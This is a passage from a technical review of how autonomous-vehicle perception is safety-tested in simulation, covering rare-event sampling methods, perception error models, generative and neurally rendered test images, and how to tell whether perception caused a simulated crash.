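which is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail, or the *failure distribution*. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run would give the right answer. In the example, this proposal misses all twelve images every time. But the formula contains μ, the quantity the tester is looking for, and with a real system nobody knows in advance which runs fail. Practical methods therefore approach q* in stages.

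### Reaching rare failures in stages

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes how the cross-entropy method, introduced earlier as an optimiser, can also estimate probabilities. The method sets a threshold for each batch of runs, such as the score that separates the worst 1 per cent from the rest, and tightens it from batch to batch until it reaches the real failure limit. When it refits its proposal distribution to the worst runs, it multiplies each run's contribution by the run's weight, so the distribution moves towards failures that are likely under p, not just severe ones. It then estimates the failure probability from a final batch drawn from the finished proposal.

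In the running example, the perception system misses the lead car in the first image after it brakes in about ten of the first 1,000 random runs, and those runs end with a gap of 23 metres instead of 25. Refitting the sampling distribution to those ten runs makes that miss common, so the next batch includes runs in which the system also misses the car in the second image. Repeating the refitting produces longer strings of misses, until some runs break the 2-metre rule.

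*Multilevel splitting* uses similar levels but doesn't fit a distribution. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(gap ≤ 1) = P(gap ≤ 23) × P(gap ≤ 21, given gap ≤ 23) × … × P(gap ≤ 1, given gap ≤ 3).

The tester keeps the runs that reach a level, copies them, and makes random changes to the copies. These changes follow the disturbance model and never take a run back above the level. The share of the resulting runs that reaches the next level estimates the next factor. The example has twelve factors of 0.01 each, which multiply to 10⁻²⁴. With 10,000 independent runs at each level, 120,000 in all, the relative error would be about a third. But the copies resemble the originals, so the real error is larger. Every change also requires a new simulation, which Innes and Ramamoorthy consider too slow for a simulator like CARLA. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review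 that asked practitioners about testing methods, found that they already use such techniques, under the name subset simulation, but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At each stage, a run whose score is d short of failure keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its original likelihood, and β rises with each stage. Because the penalty has a slope, the sampler can follow the gradient of the score towards failure. The method estimates the ratio between the total likelihoods of neighbouring stages using a "bridge" distribution that lies between them. This estimate is accurate only if the two stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes each one towards the same bell curve.

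Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where they could run enough random simulations to determine the failure probability. For each task, every method was allowed the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The errors below are root-mean-square relative errors over ten trials.

| Task | Failure probability | Random sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
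|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill task, splitting did worse than random sampling. The failures there occupy a thin, curved region, which Sinha and colleagues explain is hard to explore with small random changes. The two racing cars are the closest to a vehicle with learned perception, because they drive from images. Their average scores are almost the same, at 903 and 899, yet one car fails more than twice as often. But the search varied the shape of the track and did not alter the images. Even the best method had an error of a third to a half. For these two cars, the table shows only how much the estimates scattered, because 2 million random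 runs were too few to determine the true failure probability precisely.

The advantage of these methods over random sampling depends on how rare the failure is. In a simple test problem, random sampling was more efficient for failure probabilities above about one in a thousand, because the staged methods use many runs to get started.

### Two studies of traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a car on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with five other vehicles. They learned the disturbance model from recordings of real traffic by training neural networks to imitate human drivers. The search varied the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds, along with 404 of the parameters that determine how they drive. One version of the car steered with a network that took in rendered camera images and simulated lidar, so the test included perception, but the disturbances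 were all in the traffic.

The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as random sampling. In the scenarios drawn from its proposal distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. But its probability estimates were lower than those from random sampling. For the version without a camera, 1.3 million random runs put the probability of coming within 0.19 seconds of a collision at 1.33 × 10⁻³, while the cross-entropy method gave 1.08 × 10⁻³. For the version with a camera, the probability of coming within 0.24 seconds was 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ by random sampling and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ by the cross-entropy method. Both gaps are about two and a half standard errors. Chance could explain them, but a proposal distribution that rarely produces some kinds of failure would also give estimates that are too low.

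*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger savings. Its simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that a neural network occasionally makes one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training data contain almost no information about them, so Feng and colleagues trained the network only on moments when a manoeuvre could noticeably affect the risk of a crash, which were under 1 per cent of the total.

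On a two-lane highway, the vehicle under test crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of ordinary 400-metre simulation runs. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 1.9 × 10⁸ ordinary runs. The method Feng and colleagues used needed 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. They also ran 234 million ordinary simulations, and the crash rate agreed with their method's estimate.

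They then drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual cars on two test tracks. They estimated the crash rate after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while random sampling would have needed more than 20 million on each. They used simplified models of the other drivers to make the experiments practical, so the crash rates don't describe real traffic. The tests also didn't cover perception, because the simulator sent the other cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio.

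### A cheap stand-in for the detector

To estimate how often perception causes a crash, a tester needs a disturbance model for perception. Running the real detector on simulated images gives the wrong error rate if those images look unlike real ones. A *perception error model* predicts the probability that the real detector would miss an object, using facts the simulator already knows, such as the object's distance and how much of it is hidden, so it needs no images. The simulator then uses that probability to draw a hit or a miss at random and passes the result to the planner. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulation need not be photorealistic if the model errs in the same situations as the real detector. They add that rendering and processing images would make each simulation take about ten times as much computation.

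Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a model of perception errors should capture the object's position relative to the sensors, properties such as its size and colour, the light and weather, and how errors develop over time. *PEM* (2023) adds occlusion, where one object hides another. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, fit an error model to data from simulation runs to supply the likelihoods that adaptive stress testing needs. Because the data are simulated, any flaws in the simulated sensors carry over to the model.

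Piazzoni and colleagues replaced Apollo's perception stage with hand-made error models and had the car follow another to a red light. The error model switched at random between "detected" and "not detected", and they varied the share of time spent in each state and how long each spell lasted. Detecting the lead car more of the time reduced collisions only until it was detected about 75 per cent of the time. The length of the longest detection gap mattered far more, and even a detector that often missed the car could avoid a collision if its gaps were short.

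With a crossing pedestrian, by contrast, frequent short interruptions were dangerous, because the tracker started over after each one and couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed. Apollo then failed to predict that the pedestrian would step into its path. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to the March 2018 accident in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

### An emergency brake that almost never fails

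Innes and Ramamoorthy combined a learned error model with importance sampling. They trained YOLOv3, an object detector, on traffic photographs from KITTI and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found. They then trained a small neural network to predict the result from 14 inputs describing the type of obstacle, its position and orientation, and how much of it was hidden. Given a randomly chosen detected obstacle and a randomly chosen missed one, this network assigns the detected one a higher probability of detection 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of what makes YOLO miss an obstacle isn't in the inputs, which leave out the weather, the time of day and reflections. The model also can't reproduce cases where YOLO reports an obstacle that isn't there.

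In CARLA, one car followed another at 70 km/h from 15 metres behind, and the lead car braked abruptly. The follower braked hard whenever its detector reported an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run had 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the error model determined at each step whether the detector found the lead car. A run failed if it broke the 2-metre rule.

The proposal was another small network, which set the detection probability from the distance between the cars. It was trained over the ten batches described earlier, with thresholds that tightened as in the cross-entropy method. Because a run's weight is a product of 100 ratios, the weights varied so widely that a few runs would have dominated the training. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raised each weight to the power 0.1 during training, which reduces a ratio of 10⁴⁰ between two weights to 10⁴. They used the full weights for the final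 estimate.

They compared this with random sampling and with a crude proposal that detected the lead car half the time, whatever the distance. The estimates are averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Runs that failed | Estimated failure probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Crude proposal | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Crude proposal | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
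| Learned proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude proposal's estimate was 18,000 times higher with 1,000 runs than with 100, a difference of about 100,000 times the standard error at 100 runs. With 100 runs, it looks like the best method in the table because it caused the most failures and its standard error is only 18 per cent of its estimate. The learned proposal's estimate is higher than the crude proposal's 1,000-run estimate by a factor of 10²⁹.

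### How an estimate can be confidently wrong

In the most likely crashes, the detector works normally until the cars are close and then misses the lead car. The crude proposal, which makes the detector miss the lead car in half of all images, almost never produces such a run. Its crashes contain dozens of unnecessary misses, each of which makes the run far less likely under the error model. The learned proposal left the detection probability almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it only as the cars got close.

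The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tester uses a proposal that misses each image in a ten-second run with probability one half, although only the first twelve images after the lead car brakes matter. In a million runs, about 244 would fail. But each of those would also miss around 44 of the other 88 images, and even the most probable of them would probably miss about 30. The estimate would be roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, whereas the true probability is 10⁻²⁴.

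The standard error can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong, because the tester computes it from the same runs. It measures how much the weights in the sample differ, and the heavy weights that would correct the estimate aren't in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this *under-coverage* and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal often produces the rare event. The estimate is guaranteed to be right on average, but that average includes very rare samples with enormous weights. Nearly every other sample gives too low a value, which makes the system look safer than it is.

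Feng and colleagues saw a similar error in a case where they could check the answer. When they trained their network only on runs from its own current proposal, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. If the proposal never generates a manoeuvre that leads to a likely crash, training on its own runs can't reveal the omission. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging proposal that follows normal traffic 99 per cent of the time.

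Innes and Ramamoorthy had no such check, because confirming a probability near 10⁻¹⁵ would take far too many random runs. They judged each proposal by how often it caused crashes and how likely those crashes were under the error model. They also noted that the crude estimate moved towards the learned one as the number of runs grew. These results favour the learned proposal over the crude one, but they don't show that 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ is right. The similar estimates from the other robustness measures don't show it either, because those proposals also depended only on distance and could have missed the same failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for a finite number of runs, but these bounds also apply only to the disturbance model the tester supplies.

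If the estimate were right, a fleet making a billion such emergency stops a year would have one failure every 200,000 years. No camera-based braking system is that reliable, so even if the sampling was accurate, the error model must be leaving something out.

### When misses come together

Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how rare a failure can be with a vehicle that crashes if its detector misses an obstacle for a full second. The detector processes 20 images a second and finds the obstacle in 99 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in 20 consecutive images is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

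Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something blinds the detector for the whole second, such as low sun behind the obstacle. The probability of a crash is then

0.9999 × 10⁻⁴⁰ + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The two answers differ by a factor of 10³⁶, but the detector's overall miss rate rises only from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the two detectors.

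The braking study's error model is less crude than a fixed 1 per cent miss probability, because its miss probability varies with distance and occlusion. But given these inputs, it draws each image's result independently, so it can't represent an encounter in which the lead car is hard to see throughout for a reason the inputs don't include. Importance sampling can't fix this, since it only estimates the probability of failure under the model.

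Real misses do cluster in time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a lidar detector losing a car in KITTI for three time steps in a row, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) ran PointPillars on 25,200 frames of recorded driving, about 1.4 hours, and found three safety-relevant misses lasting 17 frames in total, so at least one lasted six frames or more. If misses at this overall rate were independent, a run of six would occur about once in 400 trillion such recordings. *TRIM* (2026) adds indirect evidence from nuScenes, where a monitor that used a detector's internal activity over several frames was better at recognising missed objects than one that used a single frame.

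A more realistic error model therefore needs memory, and the two-state model of Piazzoni and colleagues is a simple way to add it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) goes further and models whole trips as sequences of hazards that begin at random and last for some time. The vehicle may detect a hazard at once, detect it late or overlook it. For fast driving between intersections, the paper's figures imply that an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average. Misses in the running example could be given the same average length, with the exponential distribution that such models usually assume. More than a fifth of those that begin as the lead car brakes would then last the 1.2 seconds needed to break the 2-metre rule, compared with a share of 10⁻²² if misses were independent.

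The missing numbers have to come from recordings of real driving, where the formula for random sampling applies again. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations a tester needs, but not the amount of driving needed to learn how often a detector fails to see an obstacle. If it fails in one encounter in 10,000, measuring that rate to within 10 per cent takes about a million recorded encounters. At that rate, we would expect fewer than four failures among the 37,498 KITTI obstacles, even if each were a separate encounter. The three misses in the 1.4-hour recording leave a relative error of almost 60 per cent in their rate, and provide very little information about how long the longest misses last.

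## Can generated or neurally rendered images serve as the space to search?

The error model in the braking study needs no images, but it can only repeat the kinds of error that YOLO made on recorded photographs. To find new kinds of error, a search has to show the perception system new images. Dreossi and colleagues drew theirs from three settings chosen by hand. Researchers now train neural networks on real images to get a richer set of settings. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies that use various generative models to test driving software.

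Some of these models generate a new image from a list of numbers. A related technique, neural rendering, reconstructs a recorded drive so a tester can move the cars in it. Both can expose failures, but neither shows how often the failing scene occurs on the road. A generative model may also change the object the perception system is supposed to find.

### From a short code to an image

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator computes an image from a short list of random numbers, called the *code*. The discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, until the generated images resemble real ones. A *conditional* GAN also takes a label, such as the distance to the car ahead, and learns to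 generate an image that matches it.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to training images in many small steps and train a network to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, in 20 or 30 steps in the studies below. A text prompt or a map of the road can steer each step. The starting noise serves as the code, because the same noise and prompt give the same image if the procedure adds no further randomness. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands into pixels. In the widely used Stable Diffusion, the compressed version has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, but the code for an image of 424 by 800 pixels still has about 21,000 numbers.

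Searching over codes is easier than searching over pixels because most codes produce a plausible image, whereas almost no pixel pattern is one. A small change to the code also tends to make a small change to the scene, such as a slightly longer shadow. Similar codes therefore often get similar scores, which simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation rely on. If the tester has access to the detector's internals, she can calculate how each number in the code affects the detector's error and adjust the code to increase that error.

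### A guarantee over every generated image

If the generator is small enough, a tester can prove properties of all the images it can produce, not just search them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for the taxiing controller that Julian and colleagues had steered off the taxiway by altering pixels.

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway in the same flight simulator. It takes four numbers and outputs the 128-pixel images that the controller uses. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The other two encode whatever else changes along the runway, mainly how much of a painted dash the camera sees. Connecting the generator's output directly to the controller produced a single network with four inputs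 instead of 128, which verification software could handle.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the software calculated the lowest and highest steering angle, φ, that any position, heading and code in the cell could produce. If p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading, v the speed, L the distance between the front and back wheels and Δt the time step, then the next state cannot exceed

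p = p_max + v Δt sin θ_max and θ = θ_max + (v/L) Δt tan φ_max,

and the minimum values give the lower limits in the same way. Every cell that overlaps this range counts as reachable. A starting cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads off the runway. The ranges are somewhat too wide, so the method can raise a false alarm, but it can't overlook a failure within its assumptions.

Katz and colleagues proved that if the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. An aircraft that starts within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The calculation allows any code at every step, so it also covers a dash that stays out of view for many images in a row.

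The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To find out how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest generated one, on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The worst match for their chosen generator showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Another generator they trained seemed to draw only the gaps between dashes, a common GAN failure called *mode collapse*. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images with a dash in view. They also restricted each number in the code to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, because images near the limits often contained artefacts. This excluded 36 per cent of the possible codes but hardly changed the distances.

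The guarantee doesn't extend to a real image, even if a generated image is only a small distance from it. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway with pixel changes of 0.028, which move an image a distance of at most 0.32. Their result doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce this kind of noise. The proof also leaves out other weather and times of day, which Katz and colleagues plan to add.

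### Keeping the label true

Images from a road camera are too large for this kind of proof, so researchers search them for failures instead. They have to stop the generator from changing whatever the perception system is supposed to find. If the generator paints over a car, the detector is right to report no car, and the supposed failure is a mislabelled image.

The most direct protection is to leave the object's pixels unchanged. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, cut a vehicle out of a photograph and had Stable Diffusion repaint everything around it, with prompts such as fog, glare or autumn leaves. At each denoising step, they adjusted the image to increase the detector's error. In 6.58 per cent of the generated images, the detector missed the vehicle, misclassified it or reported an object that wasn't there. In the examples shown, the failure persisted after they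 recoloured the car or changed the season. They don't report the failure rate without the adjustment, so it's unclear how much the search contributed.

Keeping the car's original pixels preserves the label "car", but it can make the scene physically wrong. A car photographed in clear daylight stays sharp and bright when the generator surrounds it with fog or darkness. The repainted background also has no labels, so when the detector reports an extra object, only a person looking at the image can decide whether the generator painted something resembling that object. The detector reported an extra object in 27 of the 81 failing car images that Zarei and colleagues examined. Some images contained uneven road markings, unnatural text or odd objects.

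The second approach gives the generator a map of what it must show. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, tested MapTR, a network that draws a map of lane lines and road edges from six cameras. They converted real nuScenes images into codes, added noise, and ran the last 6 of 20 denoising steps with the true road layout as a condition. They then adjusted the codes 30 times, using the gradient of MapTR's error. In some runs they also steered the image towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface".

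On 100 scenes, the search reduced the number of road edges MapTR detected per scene from 8.14 to 3.44, or by 57.7 per cent. A simple planner that used the resulting maps crossed a road edge in 52 per cent of the scenes. A direct attack on the pixels removed 72 per cent of the edges, but when Wang and colleagues tried to make MapTR detect edges that did not exist, only the search over codes succeeded.

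Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, classified 80 and 84 per cent of the altered images as realistic, compared with 97 and 99 per cent of real ones. These ratings don't show whether the road edge was still visible. If the generator had blurred the edge into the pavement, MapTR would have had nothing to find. In a smaller test on three scenes, the smallest permitted change to the codes altered the pixels by only about 1 per cent of their range, yet MapTR lost 45.5 per cent of the edges. A change that small wouldn't look like a new shadow or a wet road, so some of these failures may have more in common with pixel attacks than with weather.

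A third approach checks each image after the generator has made it. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered camera images from Udacity's driving simulator while a lane-keeping system used them to drive. A separate network marked the road in the original and altered images, and they discarded the altered image if the road's shape differed too much between the two. They also left out rain and snow. A slippery road can require different steering around the same bend, but altering the image would not change the simulator's physics.

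To test the check, Baresi and colleagues asked people to compare 108 pairs of images, and the judges reached a consensus on 87. The check had accepted 51 of those, but people said the road had changed in 3 of them. Baresi and colleagues report this as 3 per cent of all 87 pairs, but the error rate among accepted images, 6 per cent, matters more to a tester. The check had also rejected 16 images that people considered correct.

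Baresi and colleagues then ran 108 simulations, one for each combination of four driving systems, nine conditions and three ways of altering the image. They counted 600 collisions and departures from the road, compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and lighting settings. But 411 of the 600 came from one method, which edits the whole image from a written instruction. The check had rejected 48 per cent of its images, and people rated those that passed as the least realistic. The other two methods first repaint only what lies outside the road, and caused 97 and 92 failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that less realistic images may mislead the driving systems. The higher count is therefore not evidence that editing by instruction is the better test.

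### Does a likely code mean a common scene?

The distribution of a generator's codes may not supply the disturbance model that adaptive stress testing and importance sampling need. The tester knows this distribution. Katz and colleagues, for example, drew each number in the code uniformly from between −1 and 1 when training their generator. But the distribution only describes how often the generator produces an image, which may differ greatly from how often a camera on the road captures that scene.

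At best, a generator reproduces the mix of images in its training data. Wang and colleagues' generator learned from nuScenes, which covers two cities. Stable Diffusion learned from images on the internet, where photos of sunsets are more common than photos of drizzle. A generator can also lose part of the mix during training, as happened with the one that drew only the gaps between dashes.

In the running example, suppose that low sun blinds the network in one encounter in 10,000. If engineers have collected such images until they make up 1 per cent of the generator's training data, randomly drawn codes will give an estimated failure probability near 1 per cent, a hundred times too high. If they train the generator on 1,000 ordinary encounters instead, the data will probably contain no such image, and the estimate may stay at zero however many codes they draw. As with the braking study's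 error model, importance sampling can't correct either estimate.

None of the three diffusion studies measured how often its scenes occur, so all three searches are falsification. Baresi and colleagues chose conditions from a list, Zarei and colleagues chose them by prompt, and Wang and colleagues limited how far each number in the code could move. Wang and colleagues also show that MapTR makes similar errors on unaltered images. Among 150 of the worst nuScenes samples, the planner's path crossed a road edge in up to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the type of error. These results make these types of failure more credible, but they don't give the probability of any image the search produced.

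A tester could reduce the problem by taking the height of the sun, the amount of rain and the positions of other cars from records, and using the code only for the rest of the scene's appearance. The generator could then still distort how likely each appearance is under given conditions, but not how likely the conditions are.

Generating images one at a time also makes it harder to reproduce failures that develop over time. Baresi and colleagues note that consecutive images from a diffusion model can differ drastically. In reality, low sun might blind the camera for all twelve images needed to break the 2-metre rule, but a generator that adds the glare separately to each image might hide the car in one and show it in the next.

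### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural rendering keeps the scene consistent, because every image comes from the same three-dimensional model. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a network that returns a colour c and a density σ for any point in space, seen from any direction. To compute a pixel, the program samples points along the camera's line of sight and adds up their colours:

pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ (1 − e^(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ, with Tᵢ = e^(−(σ₁δ₁ + … + σᵢ₋₁δᵢ₋₁)),

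where δᵢ is the spacing between points and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the points in front. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded images, and the program can then render views from positions the camera never occupied. For traffic scenes, developers model each vehicle separately from the background, so a tester can remove it, turn it or give it a new path.

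*Gaussian splatting* stores the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs and projects them onto the image. This is usually faster than querying a network at many points for every pixel.

With either technique, the search can vary the position and speed of a car instead of an abstract code. The tester placed the car, so she knows what the perception system should report. Recorded traffic can supply a disturbance model for the car's motion.

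Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used NeRFs in *NeuroNCAP* to build crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. They chose 14 nuScenes sequences of about 20 seconds each. In each scenario they removed all the moving road users, then put one vehicle back so that the tested car would collide with it in about four seconds if the car did nothing. The vehicle stood still in the lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed. The tests ran in closed loop, with a simple model of how the car moves.

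A run without a collision earns 5 points. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction),

so a system that halves the speed of the impact gets 2 points. The tests randomise the scenarios without searching for the worst ones, but an optimiser could vary the same settings.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two systems that turn camera images into a planned path. In their original configurations, UniAD crashed in 69 per cent of runs and VAD in 92 per cent. The researchers attribute these crashes more to planning than to perception. That conclusion depends on perception working normally on rendered images, which they checked in two ways.

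They first rendered the original drives without moving anything and compared the results with the real images. On a detection score from 0 to 1, UniAD got 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the rendered ones, while VAD fell from 0.449 to 0.413. UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead was 1.16 metres from the recorded one with real images and 1.24 metres with rendered ones. They then counted how often each system detected the vehicle on the collision course in the edited scenarios. At 5 to 25 metres, detection rates were between 83 and 100 per cent, except that VAD detected 64 per cent of crossing vehicles more than 15 metres away. This is probably because VAD only covers 15 metres to each side. The criterion was lenient, because a detection counted if it overlapped the true position at all or was less than 2 metres from it.

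These averages are good enough for comparing planners, but not for searching for perception failures. An optimiser moves towards any images that make the detector fail, including badly rendered ones, so a few bad renderings can dominate its results even if the average is almost perfect. Ljungbergh and colleagues saw artefacts when objects were very close and when the tested car moved far from its recorded path, both of which are likely just before a crash. UniAD's detection rate for oncoming vehicles was 97 per cent at 15 to 25 metres and 83 per cent at 5 to 15 metres. The artefacts may account for some of that drop, although a very close car is also less likely to fit entirely in the image.

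NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians because its renderer can only move rigid objects, and a walking person changes shape. It also can't render rain accurately. So it leaves out both the crossing pedestrian who caused trouble for Apollo's tracker and the weather that Delecki and colleagues searched over.

Rebuilt scenes can also remove failures that an ordinary simulator causes. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450-metre street in Munich with Gaussian splatting and let a camera-based steering network drive along it at 20 km/h. The network completed all three runs on the real street and all three on the splatted images. On CARLA's ordinary images of the same street, it left the road or crashed in all three, after about a fifth of the route. On the splatted images, the car was still outside the corridor of the real runs for 67 per cent of the drive, by half a metre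 on average. Three runs on one street with only parked cars are limited evidence.

### Generating the drive as it happens

A rebuilt scene is most reliable near the path the recording car took. If the tested vehicle swerves, its cameras may face surfaces that nobody recorded. Newer simulators therefore generate each image during the drive. The driving system chooses an action, a traffic simulator updates the positions of all vehicles, and a generative model produces the next camera images from this layout and the previous images.

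*Point as Skeleton* (Wong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites two closed-source models, Waymo's World Model and Wayve's GAIA-3, which generate scenes according to a chosen action, layout or scenario. Because the models are closed, outside researchers can't easily test whether the generated images match their labels.

The main difficulty is that each image depends on earlier generated ones, so small errors accumulate. In the methods that Wong and colleagues compared, images got worse as the drive went on. Some vehicles also stayed almost still in the video although the simulator was moving them. If this happened to the lead car in the running example, the generator's error would make the tracker estimate the wrong closing speed, and a tester might blame the tracker.

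Wong and colleagues reduce the drift with lidar points from the original recording. They colour the points using the camera images, move each vehicle's points to its current position, and project the points into the new view to guide the generator. They also supply depth from standard shapes for cars and pedestrians, because the recording often shows only one side of an object.

To check the result on new paths, they compare where the vehicles should appear with where a segmentation network detects them. This catches many errors, but it relies on a perception network. If that network misses a car, either the generator drew the car badly or the network failed to detect a well-drawn one, and the second case is the kind of failure the search is meant to find. The road check of Baresi and colleagues has the same weakness. It may discard a correct image because it is difficult for the checking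 network, and the same image may be difficult for other networks too.

### What rendering costs a search

Song and colleagues list heavy computing requirements among the common limitations of generative testing. For example, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues needed about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to generate a 5.4-second clip for six cameras. Finding one dangerous manoeuvre takes about sixty attempts, so a search that rendered every attempt would need roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, or six months on one processor, to obtain 50 dangerous scenes.

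Seyam and colleagues avoided this by searching without images. They copied the planning part of the driving system and trained a small network to feed it the true positions of vehicles and lanes, in the form that the perception part would normally supply. The search with this stand-in took around 30 GPU-hours, and rendering the 50 scenes for retraining took another 70. But the stand-in always receives the other car's true position, so the search can't find cases where the perception part would have missed that car.

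Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) also skip the images in *FlowSim*. Their model predicts the internal features that the perception network would have computed, given the earlier features and the new positions of all vehicles. They trained it on features from real drives, and each driving system needs its own version. For UniAD, training minimises the average difference from the real features, which favours the typical outcome. If UniAD misses a car in one image in a hundred for no reason visible in the positions, FlowSim will tend to predict features in which the car is present.

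The table compares these methods with the image generators. The figures come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Computing time | Does the perception network process an image? |
|---|---|---|
| Video diffusion (MagicDriveV2), six cameras | 1.4 GPU-hours per 5.4-second clip | yes |
| Video diffusion (DreamForge), six cameras | 92 seconds to reach half a second ahead, 726 to reach four seconds | yes |
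| Diffusion editing of a simulator image, one camera | 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image | yes |
| Gaussian splatting (SplatAD), six cameras | 0.13 seconds per step | yes |
| Fast imitation of the diffusion editor, one camera | 0.012 seconds per image | yes |
| Predicted features (FlowSim) | 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step | no |

Baresi and colleagues built the fast imitation by using the diffusion model to alter 2,000 simulator images for each condition, then training a small GAN to make the same change. A test run of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes with unaltered images, 16 minutes with the GAN, and between 53 and 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The GAN also kept consecutive images more consistent. However, each GAN can apply only the condition it was trained on, such as night or a dust storm. A search can switch between GANs, but it no longer has a code it can vary to find an especially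 difficult night.

For failures that depend on where the cars are, splatting is already fast enough to render every run. A ten-second run at ten steps a second would take 13 seconds to render, so rendering a search with 1,000 runs would take under four hours. At the rate Seyam and colleagues report, video diffusion would need about 2,600 GPU-hours for the same search.

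## Is a failure found in simulation real, and did perception cause it?

A search in a rendered simulator may find fifty crashes overnight, but an engineer who wants to repair the detector first needs to know which ones the detector caused. A simulated crash has four possible explanations: perception missed or misplaced something, the planner chose badly although perception was right, no driver could have avoided the crash, or the simulator showed something that would never happen on a road.

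More than one of these can be true. In the running example, thirteen missed images lead to a crash when the cars start 25 metres apart, but a planner that kept a 30-metre gap would have stopped with 4 metres to spare. The tests below may find several changes that would each have prevented the same crash.

### Replaying the crash with true positions

The most direct test of whether perception caused a failure is to rerun the scenario with the perceived positions of all objects replaced by the true ones from the simulator. In the running example, the follower then brakes at the same time as the lead car and stops 25 metres behind it, so the missed images were necessary for the crash. If the vehicle still crashes in such a rerun, better perception would not have prevented the crash.

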